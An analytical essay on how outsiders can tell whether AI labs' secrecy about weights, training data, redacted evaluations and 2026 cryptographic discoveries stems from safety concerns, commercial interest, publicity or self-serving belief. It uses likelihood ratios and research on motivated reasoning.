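# Telling Sincere Safety Motives from Commercial Ones in AI Lab Secrecy

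## What AI labs keep secret and the explanations on offer

AI companies publish some of what they know and keep the rest secret. Secrecy is ordinary in business, and few firms feel any need to justify it, but AI labs often do. They say they withhold a model, method or finding for safety reasons, because releasing it would endanger people. That may be true, but secrecy also stops rivals from copying the work, so a lab's stated reason is not enough to establish its motive.

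The argument is mostly about frontier labs, which are companies such as Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind that train AI models at or near the highest current level of ability. A lab has a safety motive when it withholds something because it believes release would cause harm, and a commercial motive when it does so because it would lose revenue, market position or investment. Often both considerations favour secrecy, and the motives are then mixed. A safety reason is a pretext if the lab would keep the secret even if release posed no danger.

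### The things labs withhold

A trained model consists of weights, usually many billions of learned numbers. Anyone who has the weights can run the model on their own machines and alter it, for instance by training it to stop refusing requests. Frontier labs mostly keep the weights and sell access to the model. Customers of Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2, for example, send it text, receive text back and pay by the amount of text. Some other developers, including DeepSeek and Alibaba in China, release "open-weight" models, which anyone can download.

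Sometimes a lab withholds a whole model. In August 2026 Anthropic revealed an unreleased system, "Model 2", that was more capable than its Claude Mythos 5, according to SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic details unreleased Model 2, new alignment concerns* (2026). In November, Mills's *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (2026) reported, based on more than two dozen sources, that staff at both companies doubted whether their strongest internal models were safe to release. A lab can also release a model but restrict access to one version of it. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) describes two products that are the same underlying model. Fable has strong safeguards on cybersecurity and biology and is open to everyone, while organisations must apply for access to Mythos.

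Labs also withhold details of their training methods and data. Stanford HAI's *Research and Development* (2026), a chapter of its yearly AI Index, reports that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google no longer disclose training code, dataset sizes, training duration or parameter counts (the number of weights in a model) for several of their largest systems. OpenAI's public description of its training data can be as short as a sentence. Its *Update to GPT-5 System Card* (December 2025) describes GPT-5.2's training data as public internet material, material from partners, and material from users, trainers and researchers.

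Many current models write a chain of thought, a step-by-step reasoning text, before they answer. When OpenAI launched its first such model, o1, in September 2024, it showed users a summary and hid the full text. A rival could use the full text for distillation, which means training one model on another's outputs to copy its abilities.

Labs publish many of their test results, but not all. METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models, saw a private version of an Anthropic risk report and other internal data. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) states that Anthropic was allowed to remove any non-public information from the published review, and that METR was allowed to disclose that Anthropic had done so.

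In the most recent example of a withheld research finding, Anthropic and OpenAI (2026) announced on 5 December 2026 that each had found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. They did not publish their methods or the exact dates of discovery.

### From open papers to system cards

In the 2010s, industrial AI labs published their research much as universities did. Google researchers described the Transformer, the design underlying today's language models, in a freely available 2017 paper, and OpenAI built its GPT models on that design. OpenAI promised to share its research when it began in 2015, although emails from 2016 show that its founders already expected to share less later. Openness also helped with hiring. Analysts at Zeki, whose figures on staff movements Fortune (2026) reported, count publishing among DeepMind's most important attractions for research-minded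 staff.

OpenAI departed from the custom in February 2019 with the language model GPT-2. Its announcement, *Better language models and their implications*, described a staged release, with smaller versions first and the largest held back. In 2020 OpenAI offered GPT-3 as an online service, without downloadable weights. Its 2023 report on GPT-4 left out the model's size, data and training method, and gave both competition and safety as reasons.

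In April 2025, the Financial Times reported that Google DeepMind had made its vetting of research papers stricter, citing seven current and former DeepMind scientists, according to The Next Web's *DeepMind’s new research restrictions threaten AI innovation, warns Iris.ai CEO* (2025). The lab also imposed a six-month embargo on some strategically sensitive papers about generative AI. Fortune reports that the purpose was to keep competitors from benefiting. One DeepMind researcher, quoted in Xataka On's *A Google Innovation Was Crucial for the GPT Models*, could not imagine the lab publishing the Transformer paper now.

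Measurements also suggest that AI developers have become less transparent. In *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), a yearly scoring of AI developers, the average fell from 58 out of 100 in 2024 to 40. Part of that fall is an artefact, because the researchers had made several criteria stricter (Stanford CRFM, *The Foundation Model Transparency Index*, 2025). The drop in the share of companies that agreed to submit a transparency report, from 74% to 30%, is harder to attribute to the new criteria. Developers that release model weights may still be secretive about other things; DeepSeek scored 32 and Alibaba 26. According to Fudan University's summary of the AI Index, developers released 80 of the 95 notable models of 2025 without training code and made only four fully open-source.

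In late 2026, labs publish mostly about testing. They do so mainly in system cards, documents issued with a model that describe its abilities, tests and safeguards. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 runs to more than 200 pages, with long chapters on cyberattack skills, honesty and misbehaviour. It describes the training data in one paragraph, which begins by calling the data a "proprietary mix". OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) similarly has about a page on data and training and dozens on safety tests. Outside organisations, including the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), contributed some of those tests. AISI is a safety institute, a government body that tests AI models. Its American counterpart is the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI).

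System cards often refer to a safety framework, the lab's published policy on which dangerous abilities trigger which safeguards. Anthropic's framework has one threshold for models that could meaningfully help someone with basic technical training make a known chemical or biological weapon, and a higher one for models that could replace the rare experts needed to develop new weapons. In September 2026, the company judged that Mythos 5.1 had passed the lower threshold but not the higher one. Anthropic also periodically issues redacted risk reports.

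These disclosures are extensive, but they deserve some caution. They don't come purely from goodwill, since the law requires some of them. Anthropic names California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act and the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI among the rules it has to meet. The labs also choose many of the tests themselves. AI News, reporting on the AI Index, notes that developers consistently report results on standard capability benchmarks but leave most entries for shared safety and fairness benchmarks blank. They do test for safety, but they seldom report the results in a form that lets outsiders compare labs.

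### Competing explanations for the same silence

Fear of misuse is the obvious explanation for the silence about cryptography. A published method for attacking widely used encryption would help criminals and hostile states until everyone had moved to newer standards. Anthropic and OpenAI say the public faces no immediate threat, yet both have moved up their own switch to those standards from several years away to the first half of 2027. They also consulted the US government on what to disclose and when, so the government's wishes may also have shaped the silence. The sources Mills interviewed raised a safety concern other than misuse, which was how far humans can control the strongest models at all.

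Labs have a reason to keep information from rivals even when it isn't dangerous. David Robusto of Americans for Responsible Innovation, a group that favours AI regulation, compared the documentation of seven models from five companies. In Tech Brew's *Report points to gaps in what tech companies share about AI models*, he says that competitors can pick up "any sort of inch" that a company gives away. Critics go further and charge that established labs stress danger to win rules that newcomers cannot meet. Robusto also offers an explanation that doesn't involve a motive for secrecy. Documentation takes time and labs update their models quickly, so some of what looks like concealment is documentation that nobody wrote.

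Publicity would explain why a lab announces that it has a secret, while the other explanations only cover why it keeps one. Calling a model too dangerous to release also implies that it is powerful, and people suspected a publicity motive with GPT-2 in 2019 and Claude Mythos in 2026. Such disclosures can attract attention even if the lab doesn't intend them to. When Anthropic disclosed Model 2 in a document about risk, SiliconANGLE opened its coverage with the news that the company had a model more capable than Mythos 5. A company that wanted attention would have been pleased with that coverage, but a company that wanted to be candid about risk would have had to disclose the same fact.

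Labs may also keep secrets because they fear lawsuits or embarrassment. In *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research*, Strauss, Moure and colleagues (2025) count nearly 30 copyright lawsuits against AI developers and note that disclosing training datasets or usage logs may expose a company to liability. They suspect that such incentives also distort what corporate researchers study. In their sample, 4% of corporate safety papers dealt with high-stakes matters such as persuasion, medical use or copyright. But the share was only 6% for universities, which have no product to protect, so the comparison only weakly supports their suspicion. More direct evidence comes from DeepMind researchers. According to Sherwood News' *Google's DeepMind is withholding AI research for competitive advantage*, they said the lab had held back work that showed Google's models in a poor light, as well as work on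 weaknesses in OpenAI's models. Withholding the work on OpenAI's models is harder to explain as protection from a rival, because publishing it would have embarrassed OpenAI.

A lab may restrict access to a model because it lacks computing capacity. A large model needs many specialised chips to serve each customer, so a lab with too few may offer it only to a short list of organisations. To outsiders, this looks the same as caution. But a lack of capacity cannot easily explain the difference in access between Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2, because they are one model at one price, and a request to either should need much the same hardware.

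AI labs may withhold things for reasons other than safety or profit, including publicity, legal or reputational exposure, and scarce capacity. A lab that is short of chips would sell more access to its model if it could and doesn't want to hide it. A lab that fears a lawsuit wants to keep its data from judges and regulators, who are no threat to a lab worried only about competitors. A lab seeking publicity needs people to know that it is withholding something. Refuting a lab's safety reason therefore doesn't show that the lab was protecting its lead. All of these explanations can also hold at once, with different strengths for different items. For example, a company might keep its weights from the public for fear of misuse and say little about its training data because of copyright.

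### Danger, belief and cause

Disputes about secrecy tend to confuse whether the danger is real, whether the lab believes it is, and whether that belief causes the secrecy. Critics often argue that because the danger isn't real, the lab is acting in bad faith, but people can be sincerely wrong, as OpenAI's staff may have been about GPT-2. Defenders show that a danger is serious and treat this as proof of the lab's good faith, although a lab can keep a dangerous secret for purely commercial reasons.

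An exchange of letters on 4 December 2026 shows how explanations for secrecy can differ. METR had reported on how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research, and a committee of the British House of Commons asked for the passages Anthropic had removed from the report. White (2026), Anthropic's head of UK and Ireland, refused, writing that the information was "highly commercially sensitive" and "could accelerate other AI developers". White accepted that the redactions make METR's work hard for others to verify.

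There is some independent evidence on whether the danger is real. METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks at about twice the earlier rate, and that AI probably accounted for most of the acceleration. In its separate review of the risk report, METR agreed that catastrophic risk from the models of July 2026 was low, but found it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold for automated research. If AI can speed up its own development, then details that help other developers do the same might well be dangerous. Only people who have read the particular passages can judge whether they would have that effect.

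There is fair evidence that Anthropic believes in the danger. White called the findings serious and pointed out that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had publicly urged AI companies in September to slow down. Such statements are easy to make, but this one is at least consistent with that belief.

The motive for the redactions is still unclear. A company with no fear of AI would have removed the same lines, because faster rivals are bad for business. White's wording puts commercial sensitivity first, and the phrase about accelerating other developers fits either motive. The committee's chair, Byrne (2026), replied the same day that the reasoning reinforced concerns that frontier companies put competition before public safety. The letter doesn't establish that, since a company with mixed motives would also have refused. Byrne also asked for an unredacted copy in confidence by 11 December,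 and White's objection to helping other developers is not obviously a reason to refuse that request.

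## How an observation can separate one motive from another

The passages that Anthropic removed from METR's report were useful to rivals, and may have been dangerous for the same reason. Many of the secrets frontier labs keep, including model weights, are similar. A lab with either a safety motive or a commercial one would withhold an item that is both dangerous and valuable, so withholding it is almost no evidence of the lab's motive.

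### Likelihood ratios

To tell the motives apart, an outsider needs an observation that is more probable under one than under the other. The likelihood ratio measures this by dividing the observation's probability under one motive by its probability under the other. If a lab would withhold its weights 95% of the time under either motive, the ratio is 1, and seeing it withhold them doesn't help an outsider distinguish the motives. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bayes' Theorem* (2003), relevant evidence must be able to discriminate between the truth and falsity of the hypothesis being tested.

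Bayes' rule, a theorem of probability, gives the amount by which an observation should change someone's opinion. It is simplest in terms of odds, here the probability of one explanation divided by the probability of the other:

new odds = old odds × likelihood ratio

The old odds are the odds a person gave before the observation. A critic might put the odds of a safety motive at 1 to 4, and an admirer might put them at 4 to 1. If they agree on the likelihood ratio, both should multiply their old odds by the same number, and any remaining disagreement comes from those old odds.

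In medicine, researchers can measure likelihood ratios by counting how often a test is right. Nobody has such counts for the motives of AI labs, so the ratios are matters of judgment. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Inductive Logic* points out that rough limits may be enough. Someone who starts at even odds and judges an observation to be 2 to 6 times as likely under a safety motive as under a commercial one will end up between 67% and 86% confident in a safety motive.

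### A worked example

The numbers in this example are invented to show the arithmetic. A reader initially thinks a lab is equally likely to have a safety motive or a commercial one. The lab then withholds a finding that has no commercial value. A lab with a safety motive would do this with probability 0.6, and a lab with a commercial motive with probability 0.15, perhaps because nobody there bothered to write the finding up. The first probability is four times the second (0.6 / 0.15 = 4), so the odds rise from even to 4 to 1 in favour of a safety motive, a probability of 80%.

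Next, the reader learns that the lab shared the finding confidentially with a safety institute. The probability of this is 0.8 under a safety motive and still 0.5 under a commercial one, because a lab loses little by telling a body that keeps secrets. The ratio is only 1.6, and multiplying the previous odds by it gives 6.4 to 1 in favor of a safety motive, or a probability of about 86%.

The second multiplication is valid only if the two observations are independent given the motive, meaning that the first doesn't make the second any more or less likely. They may well not be, because the lab might have an agreement with the institute to withhold findings of this kind and send it a copy. Any lab that withheld the finding under such an agreement would also share it with the institute, whatever its motive. The sharing would then add no evidence about the motive, and the odds would stay at 4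 to 1. Likewise, if a lab lists five cautious acts, all five may result from a single decision.

On the same numbers, a lab with a safety motive refuses to share with probability 0.2 and a lab with a commercial motive with probability 0.5. A refusal therefore favours the commercial motive by 2.5 to 1, which moves the odds further than consent does. If the real ratios are anything like these, Anthropic would reveal more about its motive by refusing Byrne's request for an unredacted copy than by granting it.

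The example has so far left out publicity as a motive. A lab that wants attention loses nothing by withholding a finding it could not sell, and the secrecy makes the finding look powerful. Letting a government body examine it adds credibility. Both observations might therefore be as likely under a publicity motive as under a safety motive, with probabilities of 0.6 and 0.8. If the reader starts by giving each of the three motives a one-third chance and treats the observations as independent, the probabilities become about 46% for safety, 46% for publicity and 7% for the commercial motive. Safety is still 6.4 times as likely as the commercial motive, but its probability has dropped from 86% to 46%.

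The entry on inductive logic warns that an explanation nobody has listed may account for the evidence better than those on the list. Separating safety from publicity requires a different observation, such as whether the lab told anyone that it was keeping a secret. If the lab withheld a finding without announcing that it had done so, and outsiders learned of it only through a leak, the secrecy is hard to explain as advertising.

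### When both motives are present

Bayes' rule compares explanations that cannot both be true, but AI labs often have mixed motives. Two questions separate the possibilities more clearly: would the lab keep the secret if there were no profit in it, and would it do so if the item were harmless?

If the lab would keep the item secret even without profiting from it, but would publish it if it were harmless, the danger explains the secrecy and the commercial benefit is incidental. If the lab would hide the item even if it were harmless, but would publish it once there was no profit in hiding it, the safety reason is a pretext.

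A lab may keep research secret only because it has both safety and commercial motives. Publishing brings a lab credit and helps it recruit, and these benefits may outweigh a modest danger or a modest commercial loss alone, but not the two together. If the lab then mentions only safety, its explanation is true but leaves out something that mattered to its decision.

Both answers may also be yes, because either motive would be enough on its own, as is plausibly the case with the weights of the strongest models. Strictly speaking, the safety reason is then a pretext, since the lab would keep the secret even if there were no danger. But the safety concern is also real and would have been enough without the money, so the usual charge of bad faith doesn't fit. Asking only one of the questions is misleading here, because a critic can show that the company would have hidden a harmless version, and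 a defender can show that it would have hidden an unprofitable one.

If a company would keep a secret without the danger, and would also keep it without the profit, it may have a third reason. For example, a company that hides its training data from copyright lawyers would hide it even if the data were harmless and of no use to competitors. We can check for a third reason by imagining the danger and the profit both gone. If the company would still keep the secret, it must have another reason.

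Nobody can rerun a lab's decision with the profit removed, so the evidence has to come from comparing cases. How a lab treats dangerous items with no commercial value can indicate whether it would keep secrets without a profit motive. Harmless items with commercial value help test whether it would keep secrets when there is no danger. Google DeepMind's embargo on strategically sensitive papers is some evidence about harmless items, and suggests that at least one frontier lab will keep information secret even when it isn't dangerous.

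This method works poorly when the danger is that disclosure would help other developers, as in White's letter, because disclosing an item that causes this harm will usually also cause the lab a commercial loss. How a lab treats a careful competitor, or a careless developer outside its market, might still reveal its priorities, but such cases are rare.

### Sincere beliefs that suit the business

A lab can honestly believe in a danger partly because the belief is good for business. The analyst Ben Thompson made this argument about Anthropic in *Anthropic's Safety Superpower*, published in his newsletter Stratechery in June 2026. Frontier labs have lost tens of billions of dollars on models that others, mostly in China, then distil and offer cheaply. Thompson argues that to escape this, a lab has to deal with users directly and replace the software companies that now stand between them. He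 predicts that Anthropic will restrict the access to its models that it sells to other software companies, and will do so in the name of safety.

Labs also need records of real use to improve their models. With Fable, Anthropic began keeping all usage data for 30 days, including data from business customers to whom it had promised no retention. Anthropic said it needed the data to stop people from bypassing the model's safeguards and would not train on it. Thompson suspects Anthropic eventually will. Thompson also thinks Anthropic has an interest in power, and cites Fable 5's limits on AI research, which Anthropic justified on safety grounds and which would have hindered competitors.

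Thompson treats Anthropic as sincere, arguing that its safety justifications work because, "to Anthropic, they aren't justifications". In this account, the company believes that only it takes superintelligence (AI far beyond human ability) seriously enough to be trusted with it. Its policies also help its business, which Thompson calls "the most beautiful coincidence in the world". Thompson's closest comparison is Apple, which has always presented self-serving decisions as good for its users, and Thompson concedes that they often were.

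A few days earlier, Thompson had given two readings of the same conduct (quoted in Reece, 2026). A business analyst sees an understandable decision to cut off would-be competitors, and Anthropic's supporters see a "regrettable but understandable safety decision". The investor Gavin Baker took a similar view of Amodei's proposals for regulation in September. *Why a swift AI pause is unlikely* (Olson, 2026) reports that Baker thought Amodei was surely sincere, although the moves "would be good for his business over the long-term".

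In the essay, Thompson offers little direct evidence of what Anthropic's staff believe, and infers their sincerity mainly from how well the company's mission, recruitment and business fit together. The claim that every policy change happens to be great for business is too strong. Thompson recounts a dispute in which Anthropic insisted on tighter controls over surveillance and autonomous weapons than the US Department of War wanted, and it is hard to see how that helped sales. But a good deal of research supports the general mechanism.

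### Research on motivated reasoning

Motivated reasoning is reasoning steered by a person's wishes or interests towards a preferred conclusion, usually without the person noticing. Bénabou and Tirole (2016), in *Mindful Economics*, describe it as a trade-off between accuracy and desirability. A false belief leads to bad decisions, but it can also be comforting or useful. For example, people who are convinced of their own sincerity are better at convincing others. Intelligence does little to prevent motivated reasoning. In studies that Bénabou and Tirole review, people who scored highest on tests of reflection and numeracy were more prone to self-serving rationalisation on politically charged questions. Colleagues can also reinforce one another's distortions until a whole firm shares them.

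Moore, Tanlu and Bazerman (2010), in *Conflict of interest and the intrusion of bias*, tested whether people can set an interest aside when they have reason to. Participants acted as buyers, sellers or their agents in the sale of a fictional company. After giving their public advice, the agents wrote a valuation that only the experimenter would see, and earned a bonus if it was close to an expert panel's valuation. The panel had valued the company at $14 million. Sellers' agents valued it at $17.6 million on average, and buyers' agents at $9.8 million. Sellers' agents thought their role had raised their figure by less than $1 million.

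The form of payment made no significant difference. Agents on a fixed fee were biased too, even though they gained nothing from a higher or lower price, so working for one side seems to have been enough to bias them. A lab employee with no shares in the company might be affected in the same way. The bias also appeared in a separate experiment with 139 auditors from a large accounting firm. Those who imagined working for the company under audit approved its accounts 29% of the time, compared with 21% for those who imagined working for an outside investor.

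Debaters show the same effect outside the laboratory. Schwardmann, Tripodi and van der Weele (2021), in *Self-Persuasion*, surveyed 473 participants at international competitions, where organisers assign sides at random. Shortly before speaking, debaters were more likely to believe factual claims that helped their assigned side. Neither a tenfold increase in the reward for accuracy nor an hour of hearing the other side clearly reduced the bias. But the effect was about 21% of the average in laboratory studies, and more experienced debaters showed less of it in their factual beliefs.

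The bias also seems to depend on how people handle competing explanations. *Biased Agents, Extreme Beliefs* (Qiao, 2026) reports an experiment in which participants saw a coloured ball and judged which of two urns it had come from, without knowing which of two accounts of the urns' contents was correct. Paying them more if the ball had come from one particular urn shifted their beliefs towards that urn by an average of 1.7 percentage points. The shift was 8.4 points among those who settled on whichever account fitted the ball best, and 0.5 among those who weighed both accounts. Qiao notes that the wider evidence is mixed, with some experiments finding no tendency to favour good news over bad.

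None of these experiments involved AI companies. They show that an interest can distort an honest judgment, but not whether it has done so in a particular lab, or by how much. An employee's stake also lasts for years rather than an afternoon, and can be very large. In September, Olson reported that Anthropic was expected to seek $100 billion from a stock market listing.

### What self-serving belief does to tests of sincerity

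Tests of sincerity usually check whether people say different things in public and in private. In the experiment by Moore and colleagues, the agents believed their biased valuations, so such a test would have found no difference. An internal memo that repeats a lab's public warnings is therefore good evidence against a deliberate pretext. But it does little to show whether the belief comes from evidence or from self-interest, because the memo would be the same in either case.

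Sacrifices are also ambiguous evidence of motive. Bénabou and Tirole describe "self-signaling", in which people make choices that they later treat as impartial evidence of their own character. A company that gives up some revenue for safety may persuade itself that its more profitable precautions are equally well founded.

The counterfactual question about profit also becomes harder to answer. Staff who believed in the danger would keep withholding the item if the commercial benefit of secrecy disappeared tomorrow, but they might not have come to believe in the danger if the benefit had never existed. In that case, profit has influenced the secrecy through a sincere belief, and testing only whether staff would withhold the item now would not detect that influence.

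Moore and colleagues could detect the bias because they had an independent valuation and had placed people on both sides of the sale. For AI, the nearest equivalent is an assessment of the danger by people who don't work for the lab. It also helps to track the lab's own estimate over time. If it rises and falls with the lab's commercial interests while the technical evidence stays the same, the belief is probably self-serving, even if nobody at the lab is lying.

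A lab's willingness to look for evidence against its own position is another useful sign. In *Creating Convergence*, Babcock, Loewenstein and Issacharoff (1997) gave pairs of business students the same 27 pages about a traffic accident and asked them to predict what a judge would award. Students playing the plaintiff predicted about $21,800 more than those playing the defendant. When the students first had to list the weaknesses of their own case, the gap fell to about $4,700. In earlier research, telling people about the bias had not worked, because they expected it in their opponents but not in themselves. A lab that has staff argue seriously against its danger claims deserves more trust than one that only acknowledges a conflict of interest.

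### Why a convenient belief may still be true

A convenient belief can still be true. In the accident experiment, both sides had an interest in their predictions, but the judge had awarded a definite sum, and one side's prediction could be closer to it than the other's. Likewise, whether publishing a method would help someone build a weapon depends on the method, not on who profits from keeping it secret. The technology writer John Gruber (2026) likens Anthropic to a religion and thinks its believers are wrong about superintelligence, but he concedes, "I don't think we can say we know they're wrong."

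The belief may also have come before the interest. By Thompson's own account, Anthropic's founders left OpenAI because they thought it wasn't taking safety seriously enough. They may have built a business to suit fears they already had, in which case the fit between the two is not a sign of bias. This defends the general belief that AI is dangerous better than it defends later, more specific beliefs, such as the belief that safety requires keeping customers' data for 30 days.

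Critics have interests too. Olson describes US companies that use open-weight models to save money and protect themselves against competition from frontier labs. Those companies have a reason to believe the dangers are exaggerated, and the research applies equally to them.

Convenience affects how far a lab's claim of danger can be trusted. If the lab's staff would probably believe in a danger whether or not it existed, their belief is weak evidence that it exists. Their belief isn't evidence that the danger is absent either, so whether it exists has to be settled by other means.

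### Predictions for each test

The table shows how a lab would tend to behave under each of four explanations. A careful lab using safety as a pretext could imitate some of the behaviour in the first column. If either motive alone would be enough to make a lab keep secrets, its behaviour should also mostly match that column, except that it would also withhold information that is worth money but harmless to publish.

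| Test | Safety motive based on evidence | Commercial motive with a safety pretext | Sincere but self-serving belief | Publicity motive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Does the lab withhold dangerous items that have no commercial value? | Yes | Seldom, unless it wants cover for other secrets | Sometimes, but it is slower to notice dangers that don't affect its business | Yes, and it announces that it has done so |
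| Does it share secrets with people who can check the danger? | Yes, including details that weaken its case | As little as it can | Yes, but it resists if they disagree | Yes, if they can confirm the danger publicly |
| Does it accept costs for secrecy and caution? | Yes, even large ones that bring no later benefit | Only if it expects to earn the money back | Some, but it readily finds reasons why the most expensive precautions are unnecessary | Up to the value of the attention |
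| Do its safety reasons follow the danger or the profit? | The danger | The profit | Often the profit, although staff believe each new reason | The news, with warnings clustered around launches and fundraising |
| What do internal records and employees reveal? | Private worry that matches public warnings, and serious discussion of contrary evidence | Talk of rivals and revenue, with little concern about harm | Private worry that matches public warnings, but little interest in contrary evidence | Planning about press coverage and timing |

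## Whether labs withhold things that have no commercial value

If a lab withholds dangerous things only when they also have commercial value, its motive is probably commercial. An outsider can test this by listing what one lab withheld and published over one period, then rating each item on how much harm it would let someone do that they can't do already, and on how much a rival would gain from it. The ratings are more reliable if someone with no stake in the lab makes them and writes them down before looking up what the lab did with each item. Otherwise a critic will tend to see commercial value in everything the lab hid, and an admirer will tend to see danger.

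The table sorts some real items in this way.

| | Rivals would gain a lot | Rivals would gain little |
|---|---|---|
| Dangerous to publish | Labs withhold the weights of their strongest models. Both motives predict this. | Anthropic and OpenAI withhold the cryptographic weaknesses they found in 2026. A safety motive predicts this, and a wish to protect products does not. |
| Mostly harmless to publish | Labs withhold the make-up of their training data, and Google DeepMind delays strategically sensitive papers. A commercial motive predicts this, and a safety motive does not. | Anthropic published cryptographic attacks that posed no practical threat to systems in use. Neither motive gives a reason for secrecy. |

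Some items don't fit neatly. Hidden chains of thought are valuable to rivals, for example, but people disagree about whether they are dangerous.

### The cryptographic weaknesses of December 2026

The encryption that protects online banking relies on mathematical problems that nobody should be able to solve in a reasonable time. VandeHei (2026), in *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI*, reports that in the summer of 2026 Anthropic, OpenAI and, to a lesser extent, Google began telling the US government that their models were getting better at this kind of mathematics. They told CAISI and the government's codemaking and codebreaking agency, the National Security Agency (NSA). The labs had not cracked encryption but believed they plausibly could with enough computing power, and this remained secret for months.

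On 2 December the NSA and two other US agencies made the first public announcement that American AI companies had disclosed discoveries affecting some of the cryptography in current use. They did not say which algorithms were affected, and they saw no immediate and widespread threat. A day later Britain's National Cyber Security Centre confirmed the discovery. According to *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat, separate from Anthropic research* (Martin, 2026), the centre's chief technology officer, Ollie Whitehouse, told journalists that the discovery was new and valid. He did not expect criminals to be able to exploit it, and expected it to remain a matter for national security agencies. The centre had learned of the discovery from its US partner through classified channels, so its confirmation isn't fully independent, but a second government was willing to vouch for the danger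 in public.

Investors reacted more strongly than the officials. Bitcoin, which depends on cryptography to establish ownership, fell by almost 14% on 3 December (BNN Bloomberg, *Bitcoin tumbles nearly 14% as encryption alert dents sentiment*, 2026). Cybersecurity shares surged (MarketWatch, *Cybersecurity stocks jump and bitcoin slumps*, 2026).

Two days later, Anthropic and OpenAI confirmed that the discoveries were theirs. Each had separately found weaknesses while testing unreleased models, and both said they had promptly reported them to the US government. They had also restricted access to the findings and tightened security around their most capable models.

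A weakness in somebody else's encryption is about the closest a lab comes to a dangerous finding with no sales value. The lab can't build it into a chatbot, and knowing it wouldn't improve a rival's model. The companies are also withholding their methods and exact discovery dates, which are harder to classify as commercially worthless. "Methods" could mean the mathematics of the attack or the way researchers set up their models to find it, and the set-up would be useful to a rival. The dates would show how strong the companies' unreleased models were at a given time, but outsiders would also need them to check the claim that the companies reported promptly.

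### What Anthropic published in the same field

Anthropic's other work on cryptography is a useful comparison because it came from the same year and had about as little commercial value. In July, *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) described two attacks that Anthropic's researchers had found with Claude Mythos Preview. One significantly weakens HAWK, a digital signature scheme designed to withstand quantum computers. The other works on a version of AES with fewer rounds of scrambling than the full cipher, which is the most widely used of its type. Neither attack affected any system in use.

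On 30 November Anthropic published results on lattices, the mathematical structures behind the "post-quantum" standards that are now replacing older encryption. The main result was a new attack for quantum computers whose running time grows much more slowly with the size of the problem than people had believed possible, so longer keys would add less security than expected. However, outside cryptographers judged in CIRG's *Initial Assessment of Anthropic’s Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026) that, at the sizes in use today, the attack needs vastly more computation than the best earlier ones, which are already far from feasible. Anthropic had given several of them the results two weeks before publication. Otto (2026), in *Anthropic's quantum research is a reason to pay attention*, likewise reported that the work weakened the mathematics behind two standards only slightly.

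Anthropic published the attacks that threatened nobody and withheld the one that threatened systems in use. We would expect this from a lab concerned about safety. A lab that wanted only to protect its products would have had no reason to treat the findings differently, since rivals could do little with any of them.

A publicity motive explains the published papers well enough, but it is a weaker explanation for the months of silence about a far more newsworthy discovery. VandeHei adds that the NSA issued its public warning sooner than the companies had expected. If the labs had planned the secret as an advertisement, they would presumably have wanted to choose when it was revealed.

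### How much of the silence was the labs' own choice

The US government's involvement weakens the comparison, because it went beyond advising on disclosure. A Reuters story in The Jerusalem Post, *NSA weights restrictions on AI code-breaking work*, reports that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google all paused AI-powered cryptography research at the NSA's request. Anthropic's work had been on hold since October, and Google's almost stopped in November. VandeHei also reports the request but is less sure that every lab complied.

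Obeying an intelligence agency reveals little about a lab's motive. Suppose, using invented numbers, that a lab with a safety motive would keep quiet at the NSA's request 95% of the time and a purely commercial lab 90%. The likelihood ratio is then less than 1.1, which is too low to matter much. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, seems to think the decision belongs to the government anyway. In a podcast that The Jerusalem Post quotes, he called code-breaking research a "huge national security issue" and said the government was right to decide who sees it.

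The labs' actions before the request are better evidence. They looked for the weaknesses and then told the government about their progress, when they could have said nothing. This was not entirely spontaneous, because labs already had testing agreements with the government and officials might have found out eventually. But a lab that cared only about its products had little to gain from drawing the NSA's attention to research that the agency might then restrict.

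The Jerusalem Post reports that the NSA is now considering restrictions that would require any significant code-breaking finding to be shown to it first, and would require people in the AI industry to hold security clearances for sensitive cryptographic work. If such rules become binding, later silence about cryptography will be evidence of little more than compliance.

Sincere secrecy can also be unwise. In *Silence at NIST, Panic on X*, Soghoian (2026), who writes on privacy and security, complains that the people who understand the discovery are sworn to secrecy, while NIST, the US agency responsible for civilian encryption standards, has named no algorithms, so everyone else has to work from hints. He fears that the resulting panic will lead to a rushed replacement of encryption across the internet, which would cost more than a planned one and could take important systems down. In ordinary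 software security, a researcher tells the maker about a flaw, waits for a repair and then publishes. Here the repair takes years, so there is no obvious date on which the secrecy should end. These are objections to the judgment of the labs and the government, and a lab that chose badly may still have been trying to prevent harm.

### Prestige and government goodwill

One objection to calling the cryptographic findings commercially worthless is that the labs may have gained prestige and the government's goodwill from their discretion.

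The companies did gain some prestige, but publishing the attack would have brought them more. Customers and investors learned that the companies' unreleased models could find flaws in encryption that the public relies on, and two governments vouched for this. But scientific credit usually goes to whoever publishes first, and two competitors had made the same kind of discovery, so each risked losing the credit to the other or to a third group by staying silent. A lab that wanted prestige above all would have been tempted to publish, as Anthropic did with HAWK.

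Government goodwill is a more serious difficulty, because a lab that wants permission to sell its next model has a financial reason to be on good terms with the people who might block it. VandeHei reports that the NSA examines unreleased models more thoroughly than the public knows, and that the administration has rejected or pulled back several of them. *The world is not ending* (Caputo, Pantazi and Kay, 2026) describes how the White House amplified the companies' joint statement. The Director of National Intelligence, Jay Clayton, called cooperation between the companies and the government essential to America's "commercial leadership and our national security". The statement came after *OpenAI gets cautious as Anthropic courts customers ahead of IPOs* (Axios, 2026) reported in September that both companies were trying to convince Wall Street that their businesses were sound while assuring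 governments that their models were not unacceptably risky.

Government goodwill should therefore count as a commercial return in this case. The desire for it can explain why the labs reported their findings, why they paused, and why they let officials influence the announcement. The episode is good evidence against the theory that labs hide only what rivals could use, but much weaker evidence against the theory that they were pleasing a government with power over their sales.

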